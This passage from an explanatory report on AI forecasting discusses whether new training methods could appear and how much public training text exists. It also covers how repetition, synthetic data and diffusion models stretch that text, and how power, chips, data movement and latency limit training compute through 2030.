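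Yudkowsky was also right, in his dialogue, that forecasters could not graph the growth of knowledge about AI, which is what Cotra estimated worst. He had reasoned that AI would arrive before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because someone found a better method while deep learning was falling short. Alexander thinks the first now looks likely.

### The brain as an existence proof

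Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to help make future AI safe, has a more specific reason to expect a new method. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he points out that human brains have a general learning algorithm and that nobody knows how it works. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about those layers, and simulations based on these theories can do little of practical use. Yet people invented farming, computers and spacecraft with a single brain design that had not evolved for any of them. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet and that language models lack.

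The difference in data between children and language models makes this more plausible. By early adolescence a child has heard on the order of 100 million words, while language models are trained on trillions. Even Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens, or about a trillion words, are roughly 10,000 times as many as the child hears.

A common reply is that evolution trained the brain in advance, and one commenter on Karnofsky's reply calls the comparison with children misleading for this reason. But the human genome can carry little of that training. It has about 3 billion base pairs, which can hold about 750 megabytes, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between its cells, or about 17,000 for every bit. Genes can specify a layout, a learning rule and some instincts, but not a large store of facts. *The case for Claude and ChatGPT having subjective experiences* reports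 Byrnes's view that more than 90 percent of the brain by volume only runs algorithms that learn from scratch, though the essay calls this reading of neuroscience somewhat iconoclastic. Even if evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find a good learning rule, that rule would be an example of the unknown method, so the reply explains where the method came from but doesn't show that no such method exists.

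Inherited structure may still matter a lot. Byrnes mentions that deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical sign language although nobody around them used one, whereas a language model trained on text without grammar would not invent any. He takes this as evidence that brains do more than imitate, but it could equally be evidence that children inherit a readiness for grammar, which engineers would have to supply in some other way.

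The senses are another source of data. By a common estimate, the eye sends 10 million bits per second, so a child awake for 12 hours a day receives about 200 terabytes in ten years, while Chinchilla's training text was about 6 terabytes. But most of this visual data is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason well. Sight therefore cannot account for most of the gap in language learning, though touch, hearing and acting on the world may account for some of it.

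The brain's advantage in compute is much less certain. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* puts the computation of a human brain over 30 years at 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes Chinchilla's training run. Byrnes expects human-level AI to need only about one gaming graphics card, even for training, and a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022. For Chinchilla, a 2022 model, a thousandth would be 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the low end of that range. Byrnes bases his guess on detailed opinions about which of the brain's computations matter. The brain shows that learning from far less text is possible, but the method Byrnes expects would also have to use far less compute than the brain, unless the brain does much less useful computation than the estimate implies.

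Byrnes argues that such a method could exist even though nobody has found it, because some good ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, stay hidden for a long time. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that, when he wrote, mathematicians had failed to settle since 1859 despite a million-dollar prize. Many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a great deal of work to find, and Byrnes thinks the same could be true of a simple core of intelligence. He expects language models to help find their successor only as a routine aid, like a search engine, though OpenAI's results in mathematics suggest that they could contribute more.

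### Stanford and Popper

Philosophers have made more general versions of the argument. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford calls his the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often accept a theory after ruling out its rivals, which is reliable only if the correct theory is among those they considered. Stanford's history of biology suggests that it often was not. Charles Darwin, for example, believed that particles from all over the body collected in the reproductive organs and carried traits to the next generation. By Stanford's account, Darwin never considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both had developed from the same inherited material, although that idea also fitted the evidence. A developer makes the same kind of inference by concluding that nothing can beat the transformer because every known rival has lost.

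One objection is that scientists should miss fewer alternatives now than in Darwin's day, because many more people search for them, with better instruments and faster communication. Stanford has answered that professional science may also have become more conservative, because grants and peer review favor safe projects. Both points apply to AI research, which has an enormous workforce but spends most of its effort improving one family of designs.

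In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of human history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict scientifically what people will come to know. Someone who could work out today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery.

But a forecaster can often predict that a discovery will come, or what it will achieve, without knowing its content. For decades, chipmakers planned around steady increases in the number of transistors on a chip before they knew how to achieve them. Yudkowsky relies on the same distinction when he treats AGI's eventual arrival as predictable even though nobody knows its design. Popper's argument therefore rules out describing the next training method in advance, but not estimating how fast AI will improve.

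### How far the argument reaches

The same argument could be made about any technology, which suggests that it may also count against sound forecasts. No study of existing batteries rules out an unknown battery, yet a carmaker planning next year's model is right to rely on the existing ones. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky admits to making a "fully general counterargument" against predicting the distant future. The argument becomes useful only when there is evidence that a better method exists and that people might soon find it. For AI, the brain is some evidence of the first, and the field's history of changing methods is some evidence of the second. Without such evidence, a forecaster has little reason to set p high.

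The argument also gives no date for a new method. Byrnes suggests "probably 5–25 years" and adds that nobody really knows. Yudkowsky declines to name a year and advises people to plan for at most two years of warning. Alexander estimates the timing in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) using Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the rule gives an even chance of an equally important advance within the next nine years and a 25 percent chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the figures are 16 years and about 5 years.

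These numbers come from a formula: if the last such advance came T years ago, the chance that no other comes in the next t years is T/(T + t). With T at nine, the chance that no other change as large as the transformer comes is 75 percent over a three-year forecast, but only about 23 percent over a thirty-year forecast like Cotra's. The estimate is crude because it uses a single interval and nothing else about AI. Still, it shows why the same argument can seriously weaken a long forecast while barely affecting a short one.

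A new method could arrive within a few years or take a century, so uncertainty about new methods cannot justify either an early or a late date for AGI. Some people who doubt that language models will lead to AGI overlook this when they infer that it must be far off. A limit on pretraining would also not limit AI as a whole if better methods remain undiscovered.

Defenders of trend forecasts reply that long-run trends already average over past changes of method. This view owes much to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who argues that technologies worth a lot of money rarely improve in one jump, because people build weaker versions first. Applying this to Byrnes's forecast, a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that before anyone trains a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone should be able to train a cruder version on a large cluster, perhaps combined with a language model, and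 progress would show up in the existing trends. Another adds that evolution works by small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts, each useful when it evolved. A third answers that the steam engine also developed gradually, but someone who copies a finished one piece by piece may get nothing out of it until the last piece is in place.

The trend that Ho and colleagues measured from 2014 to 2023 partly supports the defenders. It includes the arrival of the transformer, so extending it already assumes that methods will keep changing. Alexander goes further and expects laboratories to adopt a new method only when language models stop improving with scale, after which progress would continue at about the same rate. But extending an average trend accounts for the next change only if that change is about as large as earlier ones, and a nine-year record with only one change as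 large as the transformer is too short to show how much their size varies.

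## How much training text exists and how far it can be stretched

Recent papers on the shortage of text tend to cite an estimate from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). It puts the data stock, meaning all the public human-written text developers could train on, at about 300 trillion tokens. The paper expected developers to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Both estimates depend on assumptions about training methods as well as on how much people have written.

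### Counting the text

Nobody can count all the text on the web, so Villalobos and colleagues multiplied three quantities:

- the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion
- the plain text on an average page, about 7,000 bytes, which they took from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages
- the number of tokens per byte, about one for every four bytes

The product is about 440 trillion tokens. All three figures are uncertain, especially the page count, which could be between 100 billion and 1.2 trillion. The researchers therefore ran simulations over the possible values, which gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95 percent range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

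Villalobos and colleagues then made two adjustments. First, they lowered the estimate to account for text quality. Earlier experiments had found that models trained better once researchers discarded most web text, and from these they judged that 10 to 40 percent of the text is worth keeping after duplicates are removed. Second, they raised the estimate because developers can train on the same text more than once. They treated this as equivalent to having two to five times as much good text. If a fifth of the text is worth keeping and repetition triples its value, 510 trillion raw tokens become about 100 trillion good ones, which are worth about 300 trillion with repetition. The 90 percent interval runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

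The figure of 300 trillion therefore already includes the gain from repetition, so raising it because developers can train on the same text several times would count that gain twice.

The largest known training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. Training sets had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2010, while the web grows by at most 10 percent a year. Villalobos and colleagues combined two projections of demand. One extends the historical trend, and the other starts from a forecast of training compute and applies the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Their median estimate is that demand will catch up with the stock of text in 2028, with an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032.

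Demand for training text grows so fast that even a large error in the estimated stock has little effect on when the text runs out. At 2.4-fold growth a year, a stock ten times as large would last only 2.6 years longer. Closed social platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that adding this text would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. They doubted that developers could use much of it, because it is private and belongs to competing companies.

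The date also depends on how far developers exceed 20 tokens per parameter to get smaller, cheaper models. At five times that ratio, leading developers would use up the stock by 2027, and at a hundred times they would have used it up by 2025.

### How the forecast has fared

The first version of the paper, from 2022, forecast that developers would use up high-quality text much sooner. Epoch AI's later summary gives the date as 2024, while the original abstract said it would probably happen before 2026. Both dates were too early, mainly because of how the first version defined high-quality text. It assumed a roughly even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which came to about 10 trillion tokens. In 2023 other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. *Scaling Data-Constrained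 Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) showed that repeating text in training does little harm at first, which raised the estimate again.

Neither finding involved new text. Researchers had learned to use text they had thought was of little value, so the limit of 2022 depended partly on the methods then in use, and the present limit may also depend partly on today's methods.

The published sizes of training sets are still far below 300 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion in 2024. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives 36 trillion for a small model in Alibaba's Qwen3 series. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human-written data. The old trend, starting from 10 trillion in 2024, would have reached nearly 60 trillion by mid-2026. Demand may therefore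 be growing more slowly than Villalobos and colleagues assumed, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their training sets, which may be larger.

A rough calculation from the newer figures gives a similar date. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of leading models grows about fivefold a year. Under the 20-token rule, training sets grow as the square root of compute, or about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, they would grow from 30 trillion tokens in June 2026 to 300 trillion in the first half of 2029.

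### What the remaining text is worth

The data term of the scaling law, B/D^β, is the loss due to limited training text, so it roughly indicates how much developers would gain from using the rest of the stock. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues printed, the term is 0.084 at 15 trillion tokens and 0.036 at 300 trillion. Nobody has trained on 300 trillion tokens to check the second figure.

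The constants themselves are in dispute. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI recovered 240 of the original results by reading the position and color of the dots in a published chart, and fitted the same formula to them. Their constants came out quite different. The original team has confirmed that its fitting program stopped too early. In addition, the published paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which sounds harmless but changes the data term by more than 10 percent. Calculating the term with each set of constants gives:

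| Constants | Data term at 15 trillion tokens | Data term at 300 trillion tokens | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed (B = 410.7, β = 0.28) | 0.084 | 0.036 | 0.048 |
| Original, before rounding (B = 410.7, β = 0.2849) | 0.072 | 0.031 | 0.042 |
| Refit (B = 2,085, β = 0.3658) | 0.032 | 0.011 | 0.021 |

The refit more than halves the value of the remaining text. By its constants, developers with 15 trillion tokens had already reduced the data term to 0.032. By the original constants, that would take almost 500 trillion tokens, more than the entire stock. The refit also raises the irreducible loss from 1.69 to 1.82, so some of the loss previously attributed to a lack of data is now attributed to the unpredictability of text. A shortage would therefore hurt developers less, but more text of the same kind would also help them less.

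Neither set of constants is very reliable this far beyond the original experiments. The largest training set in those experiments had 500 billion tokens, one six-hundredth of the stock, and the standard error of B in the refit is more than half the estimate of B.

Under the 20-token rule, a compute-optimal model trained once on all 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters. The formula C ≈ 6ND puts the compute for that run at 6 × (1.5 × 10¹³) × (3 × 10¹⁴), or 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. (Villalobos and colleagues get 5 × 10²⁸ because their chart puts the stock at 400 trillion tokens in 2028.) Epoch AI estimates that hardware limits a three-month training run to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so a developer who followed the 20-token rule would reach that limit slightly before running out of text.

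Text is already scarce in many languages. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that filtering one large web collection leaves only about 100 million tokens for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian.

After using the whole stock of text, a developer could still make the model larger. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could improve the model by as much as a hundredfold increase in ordinary compute-optimal training would, before the gains leveled off.

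### Repeating the text

An epoch is one complete pass through the training text. Most large language models before 2023 were trained for only one. To measure how much further epochs help, Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. In one comparison, they used the same compute to train two models with 8.7 billion parameters, one for a single epoch on 178 billion tokens and the other for four epochs on 44 billion. The second model's loss was only 0.5 percent higher.

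They summed up the results in a formula for the effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R\* is a constant that Muennighoff and colleagues estimated at about 15. With that value, four epochs are worth about 3.7 passes over fresh text, sixteen epochs are worth about 10.5, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16. With 100 million tokens, they cut the loss by more than half, but the best results took around 7,000 times the compute of a compute-optimal single pass.

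The formula overstates the benefit of heavy repetition, because under it extra epochs can never do harm. In practice a model eventually overfits, meaning it memorizes the training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens for 100 epochs. Its loss on new text was lowest after epoch 16 and rose from then on.

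*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) has the most careful measurements. It compared each repeated run with a single pass over the same text and a run of equal length on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 87 to 102 percent of a fresh one. On average, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five epochs for models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs for models with 300.

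The extra loss from repetition depended almost entirely on the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. Repetition therefore raises the loss more for bigger models unless the amount of unique text grows in proportion. With a billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

This result can help check the estimate of the stock. A model with 15 trillion parameters and 100 trillion unique tokens would have nearly 7 unique tokens per parameter. The 127-million-parameter model had about 8, and it benefited from around 15 epochs. The three epochs implied by the 300 trillion figure therefore look safe, if the pattern from small models holds for a model about 100,000 times as large.

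How developers repeat text also matters. Chai and Xiong found that repeating one part of the collection several times before moving to the next was much worse than spreading the repeats out. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) recommends joining the documents in a new order for each epoch and updating the parameters after smaller batches. Developers may also be able to repeat good text more times than ordinary web pages. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), Microsoft reported gains from training its Phi-4 model on synthetic data for up to 12 epochs.

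### Learning more from each token

Engineers designed the usual training recipes for plentiful text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for a better recipe for a hypothetical developer with only 200 million tokens but unlimited compute. Under the standard recipe, even adding parameters eventually hurt performance, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

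The first remedy was stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls the parameters toward zero at every step and so makes it harder for the model to memorize. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss fell steadily as models grew. The second remedy was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated best for a single model of any size with the improved weight decay.

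Kim and colleagues express these gains as data efficiency, meaning how many times as much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, reached 3.75. The 5.17 in their summary is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models. A company would not have to run a whole ensemble for its users, because a single model trained on the original text and text generated by an eight-model ensemble kept 83 percent of that ensemble's advantage.

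They repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and got similar savings. The fitted exponents for the old and new recipes were nearly the same, so the improvement seems to be a change in the constant, which would save about the same proportion of data at any scale. But 1.6 billion tokens is less than a hundred-thousandth of the stock of text. Even if leading developers could achieve the full 5.17-fold saving, it would postpone the shortage by only about two years if demand kept growing at its historical rate.

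Some researchers have proposed masked diffusion models as an alternative to ordinary, or autoregressive, language models, which predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model is given a passage with a random share of its tokens hidden and fills them in using the words on both sides. Different tokens are hidden on every pass, so the model can train on the same passage many times without getting quite the same problem twice.

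In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 autoregressive models and 100 diffusion models on 25 million to 100 million unique tokens. With 100 million, the autoregressive models did best after 50 epochs and the diffusion models after 500. Repeated text remained almost as good as fresh text for about 100 epochs for the diffusion models, compared with about four for autoregressive models. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a diffusion model with 500 million unique tokens did about as well as an autoregressive one with 1.5 billion. However, in earlier studies that used each token once, diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much compute as autoregressive models to reach the same loss.

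Critics replied that the comparison was unfair to the ordinary models. Prabhudesai and colleagues used the usual weight decay, which Kim and colleagues later found far too weak when text is scarce. Gao and colleagues tested the objection by training models with about 600 million parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. Averaged over six tests, the plain autoregressive model scored 46.8 and the diffusion model 48.1. An autoregressive model with some of its input tokens hidden scored 48.0, so nearly all of the diffusion model's advantage seemed to come from hiding tokens. An autoregressive model with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, scored 51.3.

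Ni and colleagues disagree. In their experiments, dropout and noisy inputs helped autoregressive models but did not close the gap. The comparison by Gao and colleagues was also uneven, since only the autoregressive models got the extra dropout or weight decay. It is unclear which kind of model would perform better if researchers tuned both equally well. But both teams found that random disturbance during training helps a model learn more from the same text, and developers can get some of that benefit while keeping the autoregressive models they know how to run.

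Chen and colleagues tried this with ordinary models. When they replaced 15 percent of the input tokens with random ones, the lowest loss fell from 4.015 to 3.841. Their best combination also had the model read some passages backward and sometimes predict a token further ahead. This brought the loss down to 3.805, which lowers perplexity from the original 55 or so to about 45. The model trained on only 75 million tokens, a fortieth of what the 20-token rule recommends for its size, so the gain would probably be smaller for a developer with more text.

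### Text written by models

Models can produce text in almost any quantity. OpenAI's models alone reportedly generated about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, which Villalobos and colleagues calculate as 36.5 trillion words a year. But it is uncertain whether a model can learn anything useful from such synthetic data.

The best-known warning is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in Nature in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained a second model on that text, and repeated the process. The models got steadily worse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colors.

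The main cause is that rare material disappears. If one document in a thousand mentions a fact, a sample of a thousand documents has a 37 percent chance of omitting it. If the sample does omit it and the next model trains only on that sample, the fact is permanently lost. Each generation loses more rare material and passes its errors on to the next.

That experiment threw away most or all of the human text after the first generation, which no developer has any reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested both replacing the old data with newly generated data and adding the new data to the old. The models got worse with each generation when the data was replaced, but did not collapse when it accumulated. They also proved a similar result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. With replacement, the error grows in proportion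 to the number of generations. With accumulation, the newest batch makes up a smaller and smaller share of the data, so the errors add up like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds about 1.64 however many generations there are.

Kim and colleagues point out that these comparisons controlled for neither compute nor the amount of data. Avoiding collapse also only means that synthetic data does no great harm. To extend the stock of training text, it has to make models better than human text alone would.

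There is some evidence that synthetic data can help a model learn more of what a text contains, even though it adds no new facts. In the same 2025 study, Kim and colleagues used a model with 300 million parameters to generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model clearly outperformed the first. This is surprising because the first model could not have learned anything about language that was not in the original text. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that the new model partly combines the first model with a second one trained from a different random start, and so gets some of the benefit of an ensemble.

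In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) stretched web text further by having Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, rewrite each document up to 32 times in the style of an encyclopedia article. Training on both the originals and the rewritten versions lowered the loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41, the equivalent of 1.48 times as much real text. The benefit leveled off at about 32 versions. A second method, which cut each document into pieces and inserted Llama's explanations of how each part leads to the next, was worth 1.80 times as much text, and the benefit was still growing at 32 insertions.

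Llama was trained on trillions of tokens, so it may have added knowledge that was not in the 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues argue that this does not explain the whole gain, partly because models can also improve by rephrasing their own training text. Still, a developer who has already used all the text in the world cannot draw on a model trained on more text.

Synthetic data is more dependable when a computer can check it, as with proofs and programs. A checker rejects wrong answers, which adds information the model did not have. Such tasks are useful for reinforcement learning for the same reason.

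Developers differ widely in how much synthetic data they use. According to the online *synthetic pretraining tracker*, 40 percent of the training mixture for Microsoft's Phi-4 was synthetic and another 15 percent consisted of rewritten web pages. Microsoft AI, part of the same company, describes the 30 trillion tokens used to train MAI-Thinking-1 as human-generated, so it had not yet found the supply of human text too small.

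### Permission to use the text

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens counts pages whether or not their owners allow AI companies to use them, and many owners now object. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined 14,000 web domains that supply text to widely used training collections. Site owners can use a file named robots.txt to list pages that crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, should not visit. Within about a year, new robots.txt restrictions came to cover at least 5 percent of all tokens in C4, one of these collections, and at least 28 percent of tokens from its most important and actively maintained sources. Sites' terms of service restricted 45 percent of C4.

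If 45 percent of the whole stock became unavailable, 165 trillion tokens would remain, and at the historical growth in demand, the shortage would arrive only about eight months earlier. The loss of quality could matter more, because the sites that restrict access are disproportionately well maintained and publish most of the fresh, reliable writing. Companies that copied these sites years ago still have the old text, so the restrictions most affect newcomers and anyone who needs recent material.

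A robots.txt file is only a request, and a crawler can ignore it. Site owners now have stronger ways to keep crawlers out. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on sites newly added to its service.

At least one prominent American case has been more favorable to developers. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's use of books for training was fair use, but that it had no right to build a permanent library of pirated copies. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the remaining claims, which covered about 500,000 books. At 100,000 words each, these books would hold about 60 billion tokens, or 0.02 percent of the stock. Since books add so little to the total, developers buy them for the quality of the writing.

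Paying people to write new text would not add much to the stock of training text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Those words would amount to roughly 90 trillion tokens, less than a third of the present stock. Developers could get more for their money by spending it on filtering, licensing and research into better use of the text they have. When the estimate came out in 2024, leading laboratories spent far less on data than on computing power, and Villalobos and colleagues expected a real shortage of data to reverse that.

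## How far training compute can grow

A developer with plenty of text still needs the computing power to train on it. The size of a training run is the product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that capacity in use × seconds of training

Chip production, electricity supply and funding limit how many chips a developer can run. Moving data between chips reduces the share of their capacity that does useful work, and each training step takes a minimum amount of time however many chips are used.

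Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in 2024, examined these constraints one at a time. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, training runs would reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, or 10,000 times the estimated compute used to train GPT-4. For power and chips, Epoch projected the supply in 2030 and assumed that one company could get 10 to 40 percent of it. It then calculated the largest run each constraint would allow, assuming that training lasted two to nine months.

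| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power from several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Minimum time per step | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible, and that power would become the limit first, then chips. It did not try to determine whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

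### Electric power

Epoch's estimate of power demand started from Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used 16,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip at the time. Each needed about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large, but Epoch expected chips to do four times as much work per watt. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double that, and spreading the work over three times as many days would cut the power needed to a third. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts. All US data centers together were using about 20 gigawatts on average.

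A single campus would probably have no more than 5 gigawatts by 2030, but a developer can split a training run among several campuses. The sites work on different parts of each batch of text, then exchange their results before starting the next batch. Signal travel time would add only about 0.11 seconds per batch, even around an 11,000-kilometer loop of optical fiber. Epoch estimated that the best-supplied company could get around 8 gigawatts this way.

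Power has since grown faster than the projection required. OpenAI's data center capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some outside forecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and OpenAI expected to have more than 10 in 2027. These totals cover all of the companies' work, so only part of the power could go to one training run.

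Individual sites are growing quickly too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven months. These rates suggest that computing power per watt has improved about 1.4-fold a year, slightly faster than the 1.28-fold Epoch assumed in 2024.

Long waits for equipment and permission could still slow the next stage. Builders can finish a gas or solar plant in under two years, but according to Epoch's 2024 study, a new plant waits five years on average to connect to the US grid, and a transmission line takes about ten years to complete. Electrical transformers can take two years to arrive. Companies avoid some of these delays by taking over sites that already have a connection. For one expansion, Anthropic is drawing on five sites with 1.43 gigawatts in total, so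 it does not have to wait for one developer to build all that capacity.

### Chips

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take almost 20 million H100s, or fewer of a more powerful chip. Epoch assumed that one developer could get about a fifth of the world's supply, so the total supply would have to be close to 100 million H100 equivalents. In 2024, analysts expected Nvidia to ship at most 2 million H100s.

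Those H100s would use only about 5 percent of the relevant silicon production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. The main bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins this memory to the processor. Epoch projected, based on manufacturers' plans to expand both, that output would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year, with further gains from better chips.

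By the end of 2025, the industry had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If cumulative sales grow at the same rate, they will pass 100 million in late 2027, well ahead of the 2030 deadline. Demand has grown even faster. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, despite record spending. The price of renting a GPU rose about 30 percent in the first months of that year.

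In November 2026 the largest AI data center was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch had expected it to reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July, about eleven times the September 2024 record. A 100-day training run using 30 percent of the theoretical capacity of a site that size could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With fourfold annual growth, developers would need to reach only about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026 to get to 2 × 10²⁹ at the end of 2030.

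The largest known training runs are smaller than that. Outside estimates put GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, both released in early 2025, at roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP each. Leading developers rarely publish these figures, so there may have been larger runs. Existing sites could support much larger runs, so a lack of hardware does not explain the size of the known ones. Companies also need chips to serve users and run experiments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research and development takes up most of AI companies' spending on compute.

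### Moving data between chips

More chips help only if developers can keep them busy. Training is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, and developers divide this work among the chips. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models how much data the chips have to exchange.

Their result resembles the relation between the volume of a block and its surface. Suppose a chip's share of a multiplication is a block with sides I, J and K. The amount of arithmetic is proportional to the volume, I × J × K, while the amount of data to move is proportional to the area of the faces. The data moved per operation is therefore proportional to

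1/I + 1/J + 1/K

If a developer cuts the block of work into pieces half as long on every side, eight times as many chips can share it, but each must move twice as much data per operation. With enough chips, they spend much of their time waiting for data. Larger models and larger batches of text make the original block bigger, but in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model this does not fully offset the growing number of chips.

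For a three-month run on H100s with ordinary connections, they estimated that efficiency starts to fall at about 10²⁸ FLOP. (Epoch's web version, mentioned earlier, gives 2 × 10²⁸.) The 2030 projection is about 20 times the 10²⁸ figure, so it depends on better connections. Specialized connections already on the market could raise the limit to about 10³⁰ FLOP.

No public training run has tested this threshold, but developers may get close to it soon. Epoch lists Meta's planned Hyperion site as having 3.7 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2028. Under the same assumptions as for Colossus 2, a three-month run there would use about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Newer chips should make the problem easier because each does the work of several H100s, so developers can divide the job into fewer pieces.

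### The minimum time for each step

Better connections cannot remove every delay. Each layer of a neural network needs the output of the layer before it, and the model must finish updating its parameters after one batch before starting the next. Epoch estimates that a very large cluster would need about 400 microseconds per layer for every batch, even if each chip had almost nothing to calculate.

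A network with 200 layers would then take at least 0.08 seconds per batch and could process about 97 million batches in three months. With 60 million tokens in each batch, a size that GPT-4 may have reached, the run would cover 5.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the best model for that much text would have 290 trillion parameters, and training it would take about 10³¹ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph reached the same figure with a more detailed model of training and called it a "latency wall."

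In the same example, doubling the batch size would double the number of tokens, which would call for twice as many parameters and so raise the limit on compute fourfold. Halving the number of layers or training for six months would have the same effect. But beyond a certain size, known as the critical batch size, adding more tokens to a batch improves the model less and less.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected better connections to raise the limits by a factor of 100 at most. Going further would require larger batches and wider networks with fewer layers, both of which they thought might be difficult. They added that a drastic change in algorithms could invalidate their estimates, so the limits depend partly on current methods. The wall is about 50 times higher than the 2030 projection, and developers are likely to reach other limits first.

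### An earlier warning about cost

Forecasters have expected cost to slow the growth of compute before. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), noted that the compute used for leading models had risen 600,000-fold in a decade. They concluded that such growth could not last long and might already have begun to slow, citing expensive training and a limited supply of chips among other reasons.

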